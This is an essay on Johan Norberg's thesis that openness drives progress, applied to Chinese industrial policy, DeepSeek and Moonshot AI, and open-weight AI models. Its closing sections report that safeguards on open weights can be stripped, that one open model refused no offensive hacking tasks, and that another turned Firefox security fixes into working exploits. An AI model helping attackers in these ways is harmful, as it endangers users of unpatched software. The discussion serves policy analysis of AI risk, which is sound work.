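# Johan Norberg's "Open" and what it implies for open-source AI and technological nationalism

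## What does Norberg argue in "Open"?

Johan Norberg is a Swedish historian of ideas and a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He has defended free trade and globalisation in print since 2001, when *In Defense of Global Capitalism* came out in Swedish. *Open: The Story of Human Progress* covers history and psychology, and was published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

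In *Open*, Norberg attributes human success to the freedom to explore and to exchange, including the movement of products, ideas and people across borders. *Book Review* (2021), from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes his argument that the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution began in Western Europe because the region happened, partly through luck, to be the most open in the world: "It is not the triumph of the West, it is the triumph of openness."

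Norberg means the openness of institutions, not of temperament. A society is open when its laws and customs let people try goods, methods and beliefs from anywhere. Norberg told a Cato book forum that vicious warlords ran many of the societies he admires, which were open only by the standards of their day.

### How openness leads to growth

Norberg's argument starts from people's ability to copy one another. A useful mutation takes generations to spread through a species, but a person who sees a neighbour hunt in a better way can imitate it at once. In *What Made Humanity's success?*, a summary of the book for the European Liberal Forum, Mazik (2022) concludes from this that it is better to have more people working on a problem, and that a society that holds down women or minorities loses whatever they would have discovered.

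A society can advance only so far by copying. People also have to combine what they borrow with what they already do, and most combinations fail, so it helps to have many people trying. Suppose, as an invented example, that one new method in a thousand works. If ten workshops each try one method, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 per cent. With five thousand workshops it is over 99 per cent, and the rest can copy the first success. This is true only if the workshops try different things, which is why dissent matters so much to Norberg. Innovation is rare even when it looks easy. In The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Johan Norberg Transcript* (2025), he gives the example of the flying shuttle, a simple device that sped up weaving during the Industrial Revolution. It required no special knowledge or material, yet no weaver thought of it for 5,000 years.

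If success is that hard to predict, nobody can choose the winners in advance. Norberg (2025), in *Why Civilizations Flourish—and Fail*, writes that people combine ideas "in ways no planner could ever foresee". He adopts the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that every major innovation is a rebellion against conventional wisdom and vested interests. If the people with the most to lose from an innovation can veto it, it never gets tried.

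Trade helps this process because methods travel with goods. Italian merchants came home with Arabic numerals, and the porcelain and textiles that British merchants found in the East inspired manufacturers at home. Trade also shows people that there is more than one way to do something. Migration brings in people who already have the skills, like the immigrant artisans who built up the Dutch textile industry. Free inquiry lets someone point out that the accepted method is wrong, and in a Europe of many small states, a thinker silenced by one ruler could often find another ruler who would let him speak. Norberg's modern example is the Pfizer vaccine against COVID-19, which Turkish immigrants to Germany developed with an American multinational. Norberg says the company's jets carried the genetic material across the Atlantic while governments on both sides were trying to stop flights.

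### Why open societies close

Norberg spends the second half of the book asking why people abandon openness when it serves them so well. He argues that humans learned to cooperate partly to fight other humans. Neighbours who cooperated better threatened an early band, and so did its own free-riders, who wanted a share of the meat without helping to hunt. People therefore became quick to spot outsiders and cheats, and they still are. Norberg describes an experiment in which researchers sorted students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then had them divide rewards among strangers. The students favoured their own group, and would even accept less for it if the other group lost more.

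Norberg believes that zero-sum thinking, the assumption that one group's gain must be another's loss, was once a reasonable view of the world. For most of the past, a neighbour who grew richer had probably taken something. If the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* were a single day, the time when most groups could prosper together would fill only the last minute. He tells an East European fable to show where the instinct leads now. God offers the peasant Vladimir anything he wants, but his neighbour Ivan will get twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes.

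Nostalgia makes closure attractive. *Making the case for openness as the engine of human progress*, Manville's review of the book, summarises research showing that people play down old problems and exaggerate new ones, so the past looks safer than it was. Fear then turns nostalgia into political support for closure. Norberg relies on the political psychologist Karen Stenner, who argued in *The Authoritarian Dynamic* (2005) that about a third of people have an authoritarian streak that stays hidden until they feel threatened. Then "they react explosively", in a line CEI quotes from the book, and will accept government control even if it wrecks free speech and the rule of law.

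The way students share out small rewards is weak evidence for a theory of why dynasties fall, but the psychology does help explain when elites manage to block change. In *How Civilizations Lose Their Spark—and How We Might Keep Ours* (Reason, 2025), an essay adapted from his later book, Norberg grants that elites who stand to lose from change are always present and always trying to stop it. Self-interest alone therefore cannot explain why they succeed at some times and fail at others. Norberg writes that many factors play a part and that fear reinforces all of them.

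### Song China and the Ming

Norberg uses China to illustrate both halves of his story. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), farmers held property rights instead of working as feudal peasants, and they tried new crops and irrigation systems. According to figures Mazik takes from the book, the population rose from about 50 million to more than 100 million after 500 years without growth. Ironworkers burned coal instead of wood, and by the late eleventh century they were producing as much iron as all of Europe would in 1700. Merchants used paper money, and manufacturers experimented with water-powered textile machines. Jews, Muslims and Indian monks could trade and hold public office.

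In an interview with HumanProgress, a Cato project, Norberg describes cities where the authorities kept each profession in its own quarter after dark and used drums to announce when people could go out to market. Residents broke down the walls because they wanted to do business, attend religious ceremonies and meet each other. The emperors had not planned this change, but officials allowed some of it, saw that it brought prosperity, and allowed more. Norberg told The Atlas Society that they had a reason to be lenient, because the government had an army to pay and needed something to tax.

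The Mongols conquered the Song after almost half a century of war and, in Norberg's account, kept much of its openness. The Ming dynasty, which took power in 1368 after plague and civil strife, promised stability and closed the country. Its rulers let the fleet rot in harbour, burned the maps and made international trade punishable by death. They bound people to their villages and professions and made them dress as their ancestors had 400 years before. Norberg blames these policies for centuries of stagnation, after which colonial powers could humiliate what had been the richest country on earth.

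Norberg places a great deal of blame on one dynasty, the Ming. A reader commenting at Econlib (2025) objected that war and the Black Death had already set China back under the Mongols. Norberg in effect answers this in the HumanProgress interview. He does not deny the chaos, but says the ideas, much of the technology, many trade routes and the fleet survived it, so China could have recovered if the Ming had not prevented it. But the Ming record is more mixed than he suggests. The court sent Zheng He's fleets across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, and in 1567 it allowed private merchants to trade overseas again. Norberg conceded to The Atlas Society that good historians can disagree about why the Song lost to the Mongols in the first place.

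### The Dutch Republic up to 1672

Norberg contrasts Spain with the Dutch provinces, which declared their independence from it in 1581. Spain had forced Jews and Muslims to convert or leave, and according to evidence he cites, its output was lower in 1750 than 250 years earlier. The Dutch advertised in French-language newspapers to attract Huguenots, Protestants fleeing France. Amsterdam's printers published books that other states burned. Descartes, Bayle and Locke all moved to the republic, and Spinoza was the son of Portuguese Jews who had settled there.

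Finance made more experiments possible. Risky voyages had once depended on money from the court or a few rich nobles. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, could raise money on the Amsterdam stock exchange from many investors, who each carried a small part of the risk. Its English rival had to raise a separate fund for every voyage, as Norberg explained to The Atlas Society.

In 1672 France and England both attacked the Dutch Republic. A desperate public handed power to William of Orange as stadtholder, the republic's chief executive, and rioters lynched Johan de Witt, the statesman who had done most for the golden age. Calvinist hard-liners then purged Enlightenment thinkers from the universities. Norberg sees these events as an example of what panic does even to a tolerant country.

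But danger does not always close a society, since the Dutch had opened up during a war for survival against Spain. William, the strong man of 1672, also invaded England in 1688, partly at the invitation of its Parliament. By Norberg's own account, that invasion carried Dutch ideas about property rights, free trade and limits on royal power into Britain, where they helped bring on the Industrial Revolution.

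### What "Peak Human" adds

Norberg (2025), in *Peak Human*, applies the argument to seven "golden ages": Athens, Rome, the Abbasid Caliphate centred on Baghdad, Song China, Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic and the Anglosphere. He defines a golden age as a short period in which a large number of innovations transform many fields at once. The later book devotes more space to the elites who rise through innovation and then try to stop others from rising the same way.

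In it, Norberg also borrows a contrast from the Greek historian Thucydides between Athenians, who went out into the world to acquire something new, and Spartans, who shut the world out to keep what they had. He thinks every civilisation, and probably every person, has some of both. He says the Athenians reviewed each battle for lessons, whereas the Spartans repeated themselves and never mastered sieges, supply or naval warfare. Smith (2025), in *Have we reached peak humanity?*, a largely admiring review in the *New Statesman*, calls the method "muscular broad-brush storytelling" and finds the treatment of Sparta so harsh that one begins to feel sorry for the Spartans. Sparta nevertheless won the Peloponnesian War. Norberg's answer is that the long war had turned Athenians into tribalists who hunted for traitors, most clearly shown by the execution of Socrates. He finds a similar moment near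 the end of most golden ages.

Norberg is more hopeful about the present because knowledge is now more widely spread, an argument he relies on less in *Open*. When Rome or Baghdad fell, much of their knowledge was lost, and people had to rediscover it centuries later. He told HumanProgress that the latest science is now available on every continent, so others could carry on if the leading nations stopped producing it.

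### Does the history support the thesis?

Norberg says he chose his seven cases by asking the smartest people he knew and reading the economic historians, then cutting a long list of places that had achieved tremendous progress down to the most impressive. That method excludes any open society that stayed poor. He can still make comparisons, such as Spain with the Netherlands or, better, one country before and after it closed, where the land and people stay the same and the institutions change. He uses comparison well on slavery, which all seven societies practised. As Smith reports, he answers that many other societies kept slaves too, so slavery seldom determined which ones grew. To test openness the same way, he would need to examine the many unremarkable societies he leaves out.

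Even the cases Norberg chose can be read differently. Manville points out that Athens under Pericles tightened its citizenship rules and put up barriers to immigrants, and that Britain developed through centuries of war with France as well as through borrowed Dutch finance.

The economist Paul Seabright accepts that openness was the secret of all seven societies' success but thinks the account explains too little. In *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), he compares the book to one that credits a champion football team's success to its great way of scoring goals. He asks what made these societies open, arguing that nobody can simply decide to be open and innovative. He also asks why the good years lasted less than a century in Athens and Holland but more than two centuries in Rome and Song China.

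Norberg often says that a golden age is a choice. His essay in Reason gives a better account, in which open institutions often came out of revolutions or emerged by accident because they solved a problem at a time of fierce competition. The Song treasury's need for revenue and the poverty of the early Dutch both fit that description. This is a partial explanation, but a government could hardly use it as a guide to policy.

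Prosperity and security may also make people more open. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Open*, Norberg himself draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow and Ronald Inglehart's values surveys to argue that people become more tolerant when they have food and physical safety. He also lists peace and secure property among the preconditions of a golden age. At the Cato forum, his fellow speaker Tom Palmer raised the example of the family. Norberg treats free choice in marriage and independent households as results of prosperity, while Joseph Henrich argues in *The WEIRDest People in the World* that the family system changed first and made the prosperity possible.

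The evidence fits a loop better than a one-way cause. In this loop, safety makes people tolerant, tolerance brings in ideas, and the resulting wealth pays for more safety until a shock interrupts it. This is a weaker claim than Norberg's because it suggests that a poor and frightened society may be unable to escape its troubles by becoming more open. Norberg's best counterexample to this is the Dutch revolt against Spain.

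Manville complains that Norberg never concisely defines "open" or says exactly what counts as "progress", and likens the result to an equation with two unknowns. Genghis Khan counts as open because he tolerated many religions and used talent from anywhere, and the Dutch Republic counts even though it gave its East India Company a monopoly on trade with Asia. If Norberg can call every successful society open "for its time", no case can count against his thesis.

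The claim can be refuted only if it specifies an institution, a place and a date. Norberg comes closest to this with the Abbasids, whose rulers founded state religious schools and paid scholars to teach a single approved version of Sunni Islam. He told HumanProgress that texts on science and technology began to decline where and when these schools opened, though such records could have shown the opposite.

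## Can a state-directed economy innovate? Norberg on China and industrial policy

Modern China is the most common counterexample to Norberg's argument, because it has become far richer under a party that censors its critics and imprisons some of them. Norberg thinks China's record supports him, and he has made a forecast about its future that is specific enough to check.

### How Norberg explains China's growth

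Norberg traces China's growth after 1978 to farmers who secretly divided collective land among themselves, grew more on it and sold the surplus in village markets. The best-known case is Xiaogang, where eighteen households signed a pact that could have sent them to prison. Party leaders approved the practice after seeing the results, much as Song officials had tolerated residents who broke down city walls. Village firms and private manufacturers then followed the farmers' example in industry.

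Barry Naughton, an economist who has written a history of Chinese industrial policy, supports this chronology. In an extract in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), a series on a free-market economics blog, he says such policy explains "none" of China's development up to the 2008 financial crisis. But Lind (2023), in *Why do you love capitalism?*, a hostile review in the *New Statesman*, points out that China used export zones and foreign investment to bring technology and skills to its own firms. Local governments also owned many of the village firms, at least on paper. Norberg is right that planners in Beijing did not design the boom, but lower-level officials often contributed to it.

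Norberg believes the Chinese Communist Party changed course around 2010. In a passage from *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023) reprinted by Cafe Hayek, he writes that state-owned companies produce about a quarter of China's GDP and receive about 80 per cent of bank lending, and that growth per head fell from around 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent before the pandemic. The slowdown is weak evidence, because Japan and South Korea also slowed as they caught up with richer countries. The lending figure is more useful because it shows which firms get the capital.

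In a podcast interview at the start of 2021, Norberg predicted that innovation in China would "peter out". He said an authoritarian government can move farmers into factories because it knows in advance what it wants to achieve, but it copes badly with surprises, and frightened people keep quiet about them. Under Xi Jinping, he said, entrepreneurs who surprised the leadership had gone to jail or had their share offerings blocked. He was probably thinking of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, whose share offering regulators had stopped two months earlier.

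*The Capitalist Manifesto* predicts that China "will never be an innovative, rich country" (quoted by Cafe Hayek) unless it lets capital flow to the most promising ideas, lets entrepreneurs pursue surprises, and allows a market in ideas as well as in goods.

Norberg has been wrong about China before. Lind quotes him admitting that he once predicted the authoritarian model would not survive economic freedom. Norberg's explanation, that Party leaders saw the same danger and stopped liberalising, is plausible. He repeats the prediction in *The Capitalist Manifesto*, while granting that he is taking a risk.

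### The case against industrial policy

Industrial policy is state support for chosen industries or firms. Norberg objects to it partly because he thinks nobody can identify successful innovations in advance. Politicians who fund one technology draw resources away from what people would otherwise have built. In an extract on the blog Cafe Hayek, he asks why politicians would know better than millions of investors, researchers and customers. Donald Boudreaux, the economist who writes the blog, adds that private investors also make mistakes but have a reason to admit them quickly because they are spending their own money.

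Public money also tends to go to politically connected firms, and politicians who have backed a failing company are reluctant to let it close. Norberg wants capitalism to be a system of losses as well as profits. In another passage on Cafe Hayek, he writes that competitive businesses do not need support and uncompetitive ones do not deserve it. Cafe Hayek also quotes him arguing that economists turned against industrial policy in the 1980s because governments had tried it on a large scale with disappointing results, not out of ideology. His view has not softened since, and a lecture of his published by CASE (2025), a Polish research centre, has a section headed "Industrial policy tends more often to pick losers".

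His main opponent is Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, who argues that governments took many of the early risks behind modern technology. The Economist's review of her work, *Fly me to the Moon*, lists the foundations of the internet and financial help for Tesla among her examples. Norberg accepts that the Pentagon paid for much of the research behind the internet, but he calls the result "a happy, unintended side effect" rather than the completion of a government mission. He also objects, in a passage on Cafe Hayek, that no industry came out of the moon landing, Mazzucato's favourite model.

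Kristian Niemietz, who reviewed *The Capitalist Manifesto* for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argues that listing J.K. Rowling and Stephen King wouldn't show that writing makes people rich. To show that, one would have to compare the average writer with people in similar occupations. Judging industrial policy likewise requires counting a government's failures along with its successes.

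Norberg jokes that by Mazzucato's method one could credit the pornography industry with video streaming and online payment, and then demand subsidies for it. Lind replies that pornography always had paying customers, whereas nobody in the 1940s would have bought enough jet engines, rockets or computers to justify private investment in them. This answers the joke well, and Norberg's own account of the internet helps Lind's case, because if public research money can produce happy accidents, a government can support discovery without knowing what it will find. Norberg's principles are a much weaker objection to funding open-ended research than to picking winners.

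### What studies of Chinese subsidies found

In a passage that Cafe Hayek reprinted, Norberg claims that "hardly a single study" of China's economy even tries to credit a particular industrial policy with real commercial success.

Several large studies support Norberg's view. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examines the direct subsidies that companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose since 2007. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The paper compares these subsidies with each firm's total factor productivity, the output that its labour and capital do not account for. Less productive firms received more money, and their productivity growth then worsened. Even subsidies whose stated purpose was research or new equipment did not improve productivity. Employment did rise, which suggests that officials often wanted to protect jobs.

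The three economists call their analysis largely descriptive. A firm already in trouble might attract subsidies and then keep declining for unrelated reasons. The data also leave out cheap loans, cheap land and tax breaks.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied shipbuilding, which Beijing declared a strategic industry in its 2006–2010 plan. Because China does not publish its shipbuilding subsidies, they estimated them from changes in shipyards' costs, then simulated the world industry with and without the support. They put the total subsidy at about $91 billion. From 2006 to 2013, the support raised investment by 140 per cent and China's share of the world market by more than 40 per cent, mostly at the expense of Japan and South Korea.

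Every 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the shipyards' lifetime profits. More than two-thirds of the money helped new firms enter the industry, for instance through cheap land, which attracted small, inefficient yards that later stood idle. Subsidies for production and investment worked better because larger, more efficient yards used them most.

Whether this counts as "commercial success" depends on the measure. Lind cites China's 48 per cent of world shipbuilding output in 2022 as proof that state support works, while Norberg could cite the 18 per cent return. Barwick and colleagues also estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6 per cent and increased China's trade by $144 billion a year, against average subsidies of $11.3 billion. They do not claim to have measured welfare, which is not the same as trade. Still, a government that wanted cheap shipping or a larger navy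 might consider the subsidies worthwhile.

A subsidy can help the industry that receives it and hurt everyone else, so the effect on the whole economy matters too. In *Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) put the total cost of cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors at about 4 per cent of GDP a year. They estimate that these and other industrial policies lower China's productivity by about 1.2 per cent by putting labour and capital in the wrong places. This loss in the level of productivity is too small to explain why growth halved.

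Yet Norberg's claim is false as he words it. Branstetter and colleagues list exceptions in their review of earlier work. Guo, Guo and Jiang found that firms with grants from Innofund, a state fund for small technology companies, took out more patents, sold more new products and exported more. In a later study they linked the grants to higher productivity. In 2017, between those two studies, Wang, Li and Furman examined the fund's internal records with a stricter method, comparing applicants just above the cut-off for a grant with those just below it. They found no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. The best test therefore favours Norberg, but other economists have argued the opposite.

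Norberg's colleagues at the Cato Institute are more careful. They accept that industrial policy sometimes produces a globally competitive company, but argue that it produces far more losers, at great cost. The evidence on China fits their claim much better.

### Protection and the newer economics

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, question how much studies of this kind can prove. The same correlations can appear whether a government subsidises weak firms to please its friends or to fix a real market failure. They find that more recent research, which uses methods better suited to separating causation from correlation, is generally more favourable to industrial policy. They also report that some policies did a great deal to change the economies of Japan, South Korea and China, though they doubt that other countries can simply copy them.

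They also answer Norberg's argument that a business either does not need support or does not deserve it. The first company to try a new product in a country shows its rivals whether the product can be profitable there, but cannot charge them for that information. Sometimes two industries would each be profitable if the other existed, but neither investor wants to go first. In either case, a sound project may never start without help. And a government cannot always stay neutral, because a new port, for example, will be closer to some factories than to others.

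Juhász and colleagues concede that officials lack information and that companies lobby them, but argue that a government, like any investor, can afford failures if its successes are large enough. The US Department of Energy lent money to both Tesla and Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt. For Juhász and colleagues, the test is whether a government can "let losers go". Norberg worries that politicians rarely can, and China's support for shipbuilding is partial evidence for his view. After the financial crisis, the Chinese government limited its help to a list of approved shipyards. Returns improved, but the list favoured state-owned yards over the most efficient ones.

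Even where subsidies work, the average gain is modest. An IMF analysis of many countries (apparently reposted by EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce) links direct subsidies to productivity that is about 0.3 per cent higher after three years. Productivity in the sample was growing by about 4 per cent a year anyway.

The historical objection is harder for Norberg to answer. Lind quotes Friedrich Engels, who wrote that Britain's steam-powered industry grew up under "the fostering wing of Protection". Britain restricted imports of Indian cotton cloth in the early eighteenth century, so Parliament had kept out the same Eastern textiles that Norberg says inspired British manufacturers. America and Germany later caught up with Britain behind their own tariffs. These cases show that a country can industrialise while closed to some foreign goods, though they don't prove that protection caused the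 growth, and all three countries had competitive markets at home. Norberg therefore needs to say which kinds of openness are essential.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

Artificial intelligence is a good test of Norberg's forecast because it is new, valuable and hard to plan. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, and without outside investors. High-Flyer had already acquired about 10,000 Nvidia chips. In the same year, Yang Zhilin, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, co-founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, with venture capital. Alibaba soon became a large shareholder in Moonshot. Alibaba also built Qwen, one of China's leading families of AI models, after Beijing cracked down on its affiliate Ant Group in 2020.

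The state had already provided some support. Liang and Yang both studied at Chinese public universities. In 2017 the central government made AI a national priority, and provinces and cities followed with their own plans (World Economic Forum, 2025). In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Chan (2026) describes state support for chipmaking equipment and a $138 billion venture fund whose main targets include robotics. He also says that Chinese AI start-ups are short of both capital and chips.

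This pattern fits Norberg's argument fairly well. Private companies built China's best-known models, while the domestic chips that the state has promoted for decades remain well behind Nvidia's. The comparison is not quite fair, because American export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

The firms also learn from each other in the way Norberg describes. DeepSeek reduced the computing power a model needs to select which parts of a long text to attend to, and a rival, Z.ai, adopted its method. Chinese developers have borrowed from America too, sometimes through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Chan calls distillation a serious problem but says it cannot fully explain their progress, because their published papers contain genuine innovations. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* is more sceptical,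 attributing DeepSeek's success partly to openly shared models and noting that American models continued to improve with more computing power.

Censorship has done less damage than Norberg's theory suggests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot will not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. But the rules exempt research and products that are not offered to the Chinese public, so an engineer can freely publish a better training method. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes a wider pattern in which the Party often delays or drowns out unwelcome information instead of banning it. It also notes that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025. That ranking is weaker evidence than the AI models because it partly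 reflects the number of patents, which a government can raise by paying for them.

Norberg does not appear to have published a detailed account of either company, so any defence has to come from his principles. It would be that the companies had the private founders, private money and shared research he recommends, and succeeded in spite of the Party. *China's growth machines*, an October 2026 essay by Rivaton and Southwood, offers some support by describing China as "a continent-sized Silicon Valley" rather than a command economy.

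But this defence creates a problem for Norberg. In 2023 he wrote that China was refusing to let entrepreneurs pursue surprises, and Liang and Yang started their companies that same year. If they succeeded because they were free, Xi's China allowed more freedom than Norberg thought. Otherwise, innovation needs less freedom than he believes. The first seems more likely, at least in AI, but either way his prediction that innovation would peter out has failed so far. China seems to have kept a lively market in technical ideas while suppressing political ones, and Norberg's theory gives little reason to expect that to work.

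Norberg may still be right that China will not become rich. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's innovation paradox* puts AI, batteries, biotechnology and the other new industries the state favours at only about 13 per cent of GDP. Most Chinese people work in the rest of the economy, where good language models do not make up for banks that lend mainly to state companies.

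## Does the case for openness cover AI models that anyone can download?

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI let anyone download models they have built, and other companies can adapt those models without asking permission. This looks like the openness Norberg admires, though he has said little about AI and does not appear to have taken a position on downloadable models.

### What Norberg has said about AI

Norberg's statements on AI and automation come mostly from short videos. In *Dead Wrong*, a series that attacks popular beliefs, Norberg (2017) used cash machines and bank tellers to argue against the fear that robots are taking everyone's jobs. On 14 November 2018 he responded to Elon Musk's warning that AI was "more dangerous than nukes". According to the episode's summary, Musk expected super-robots to see people as rivals, kill them in self-defence and take over the world. Norberg (2018) dismissed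 this as plainly mistaken. In October 2019, in Free To Choose Network's *Dead Wrong® with Johan Norberg* (2019), he objected to how people read a forecast that machines would take over 47 per cent of jobs by 2030, and called it a mistake to worry too much about automation.

All three videos are older than ChatGPT. The one about Musk comes closest to the subject, but it is about machines turning against people. The main worry about a downloadable model is what people will do with it, which Norberg's reply to Musk does not address.

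### The many-eyeballs argument

Norberg came closer to the question in the 2021 podcast interview in which he predicted that Chinese innovation would peter out. The hosts asked how an open society should deal with harms that openness itself causes, such as climate change. He answered that nobody knows where the solution will come from, so as many people as possible should work on it and compare results. He cited a saying among programmers that bugs become shallower as more eyeballs look at the code, and he thinks major problems in general should be handled the same way.

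The saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the American programmer Eric Raymond's essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. In what Raymond calls the cathedral style, a small group works in private and releases a program once it is polished. In the bazaar style, programmers release early and often, and users report faults and send in repairs. Raymond argued that with enough people looking, a fault that baffles one programmer will be obvious to another, and that the person who finds a fault is often not the one who understands it. People who work on shared code already tend to agree with Norberg. In *Making the case for openness as the engine of human progress*, a review on Opensource.com, Manville warned the site's readers that the book might seem to them like preaching to the converted.

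Publishing a program's code lets outsiders find its flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that encrypted much of the world's web traffic. The flaw had been in the public code for two years, but the project had only one full-time employee and few people were checking the code. Ten years later an engineer named Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second too long. Because the code was open, he was able to trace the delay to a backdoor that someone had hidden in xz, a common Linux tool.

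### What an open-weight release contains

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, usually with the code needed to run the model. Most developers keep the training data private, along with much of the training code and many of the training records.

People disagree about when such a model counts as open source. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software analysts, calls a model "fully open" if it carries a recognised open-source licence. Since 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also asked for the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build an equivalent model. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a recognised licence but withheld the training data, so R1 meets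 RedMonk's definition but not the Initiative's. The stricter definition suits Norberg's argument better, because an outsider who wants to know why a model behaves badly needs to see what it learned from.

With only the weights, researchers can still measure what happens inside a model as it answers, and companies can train it further on their own examples. But nobody can read the weights as a programmer reads code. The Heartbleed bug came from a missing check on the length of a message, and programmers fixed it by adding the check. A model has no such line to correct, because each answer depends on a vast number of weights at once.

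Even a developer's own staff find it hard to understand how a model works. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team was turning away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, though it does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Outsiders who lack the training data are at a further disadvantage. More people examining a model will find more of its faults, but those faults will not necessarily be easy to understand or repair.

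Fixes for open-weight models are also harder to distribute. A developer can change a closed model for every user at once, but when it publishes a better version of an open-weight model, the old one stays on every computer that has a copy. Old copies of ordinary software survive too, but their users usually want the fix because the fault puts them at risk, whereas someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses.

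The saying also holds only if the people looking want to fix what they find. Firefox is open source, so its programmers publish security fixes before most users receive them. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each fix had shown the model where the hole was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the attacks needed only one click from the victim, and the cost was roughly $1,000. Raymond's argument depended on skilled attention being scarce and mostly friendly. AI makes that attention easier to get for both attackers and defenders, and attackers gain whenever users are slow to update.

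### Who benefits from open models

The market for open models resembles Norberg's picture of many attempts and few successes, in which others can copy whatever works. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks 324 open models, counts 23 that beat every open model before them. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models and far more open developers, although users concentrate on a few. It also describes very large savings once an open model can do a given task. Customers keep paying for the best closed models because they can do valuable work that open ones cannot yet do.

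Access matters as much as price. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI and the Future*, a January 2025 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, points out that many governments do not want to send their citizens' data to a foreign company, and some have laws against it. They could run an open model on their own machines. The maker of a smoke detector or a television could also build in a small open model instead of training one, and one version of R1 is small enough for an iPhone. Chatham House, the London policy institute, worries that without open models, councils, schools and libraries would depend on systems that a few corporations control.

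Others doubt that open models take power away from large companies. David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that free weights don't change who controls the computing power, the data and the route to customers. Free tools can even strengthen a large company. Meta, for example, can easily adopt what outside developers build with PyTorch, the AI software it created and gave away. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, agrees that open models have not broken up the existing oligopolies. He adds that the makers of open models talk about "democratization" and "innovation" to win exemptions from regulation.

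The first criticism holds up only in part. Meta dominated open models in 2023, but many of the best now come from younger companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Those companies still need scarce chips and wealthy backers, however, so open release has helped people who use AI more than people who want to train it. On exemptions, Norberg's principles would put him closer to Atkinson than one might expect, because he objects when companies seek special treatment from the state, such as an exemption from a rule that binds their competitors.

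### How strong is the evidence of misuse?

Ball, who favours open models, concedes that anyone who holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards with enough effort. Some models require very little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, meaning research that can serve both medicine and weapons.

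An AI model may agree to help without being much help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Assistance from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 could not turn just any amateur into a virologist.

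Models have improved a great deal since then. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated its model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known rather than new weapons. This was a precaution and does not show that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help. It is still a reason not to rely on the trial for much longer, because open models have already overtaken the ones the novices used. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help and could do more with it.

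The evidence on hacking is stronger, since Epoch's Firefox result was a working attack. The security newsletter Risky Business discusses a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's most capable models). The newsletter reads the warning to mean that nobody can now reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users, and it agrees.

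Norberg's own history includes a case of this kind. He told HumanProgress that the Romans treated openness as a weapon, copying their swords from Spain and their shipbuilding from Carthage. His point is that borrowing made Rome strong, but Rome later destroyed Carthage.

### How much time do defenders have?

Open models trail closed ones, so a dangerous ability usually appears first in a model whose developer can monitor its users and cut them off. The delay before an open model catches up gives defenders time to prepare.

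Estimates of the delay depend on the test. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best open model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones on a general index of ability. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated a delay of six to seven months for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025.

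General indexes may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally. The hacking figures are therefore a better guide to open models' hacking ability than a general index is.

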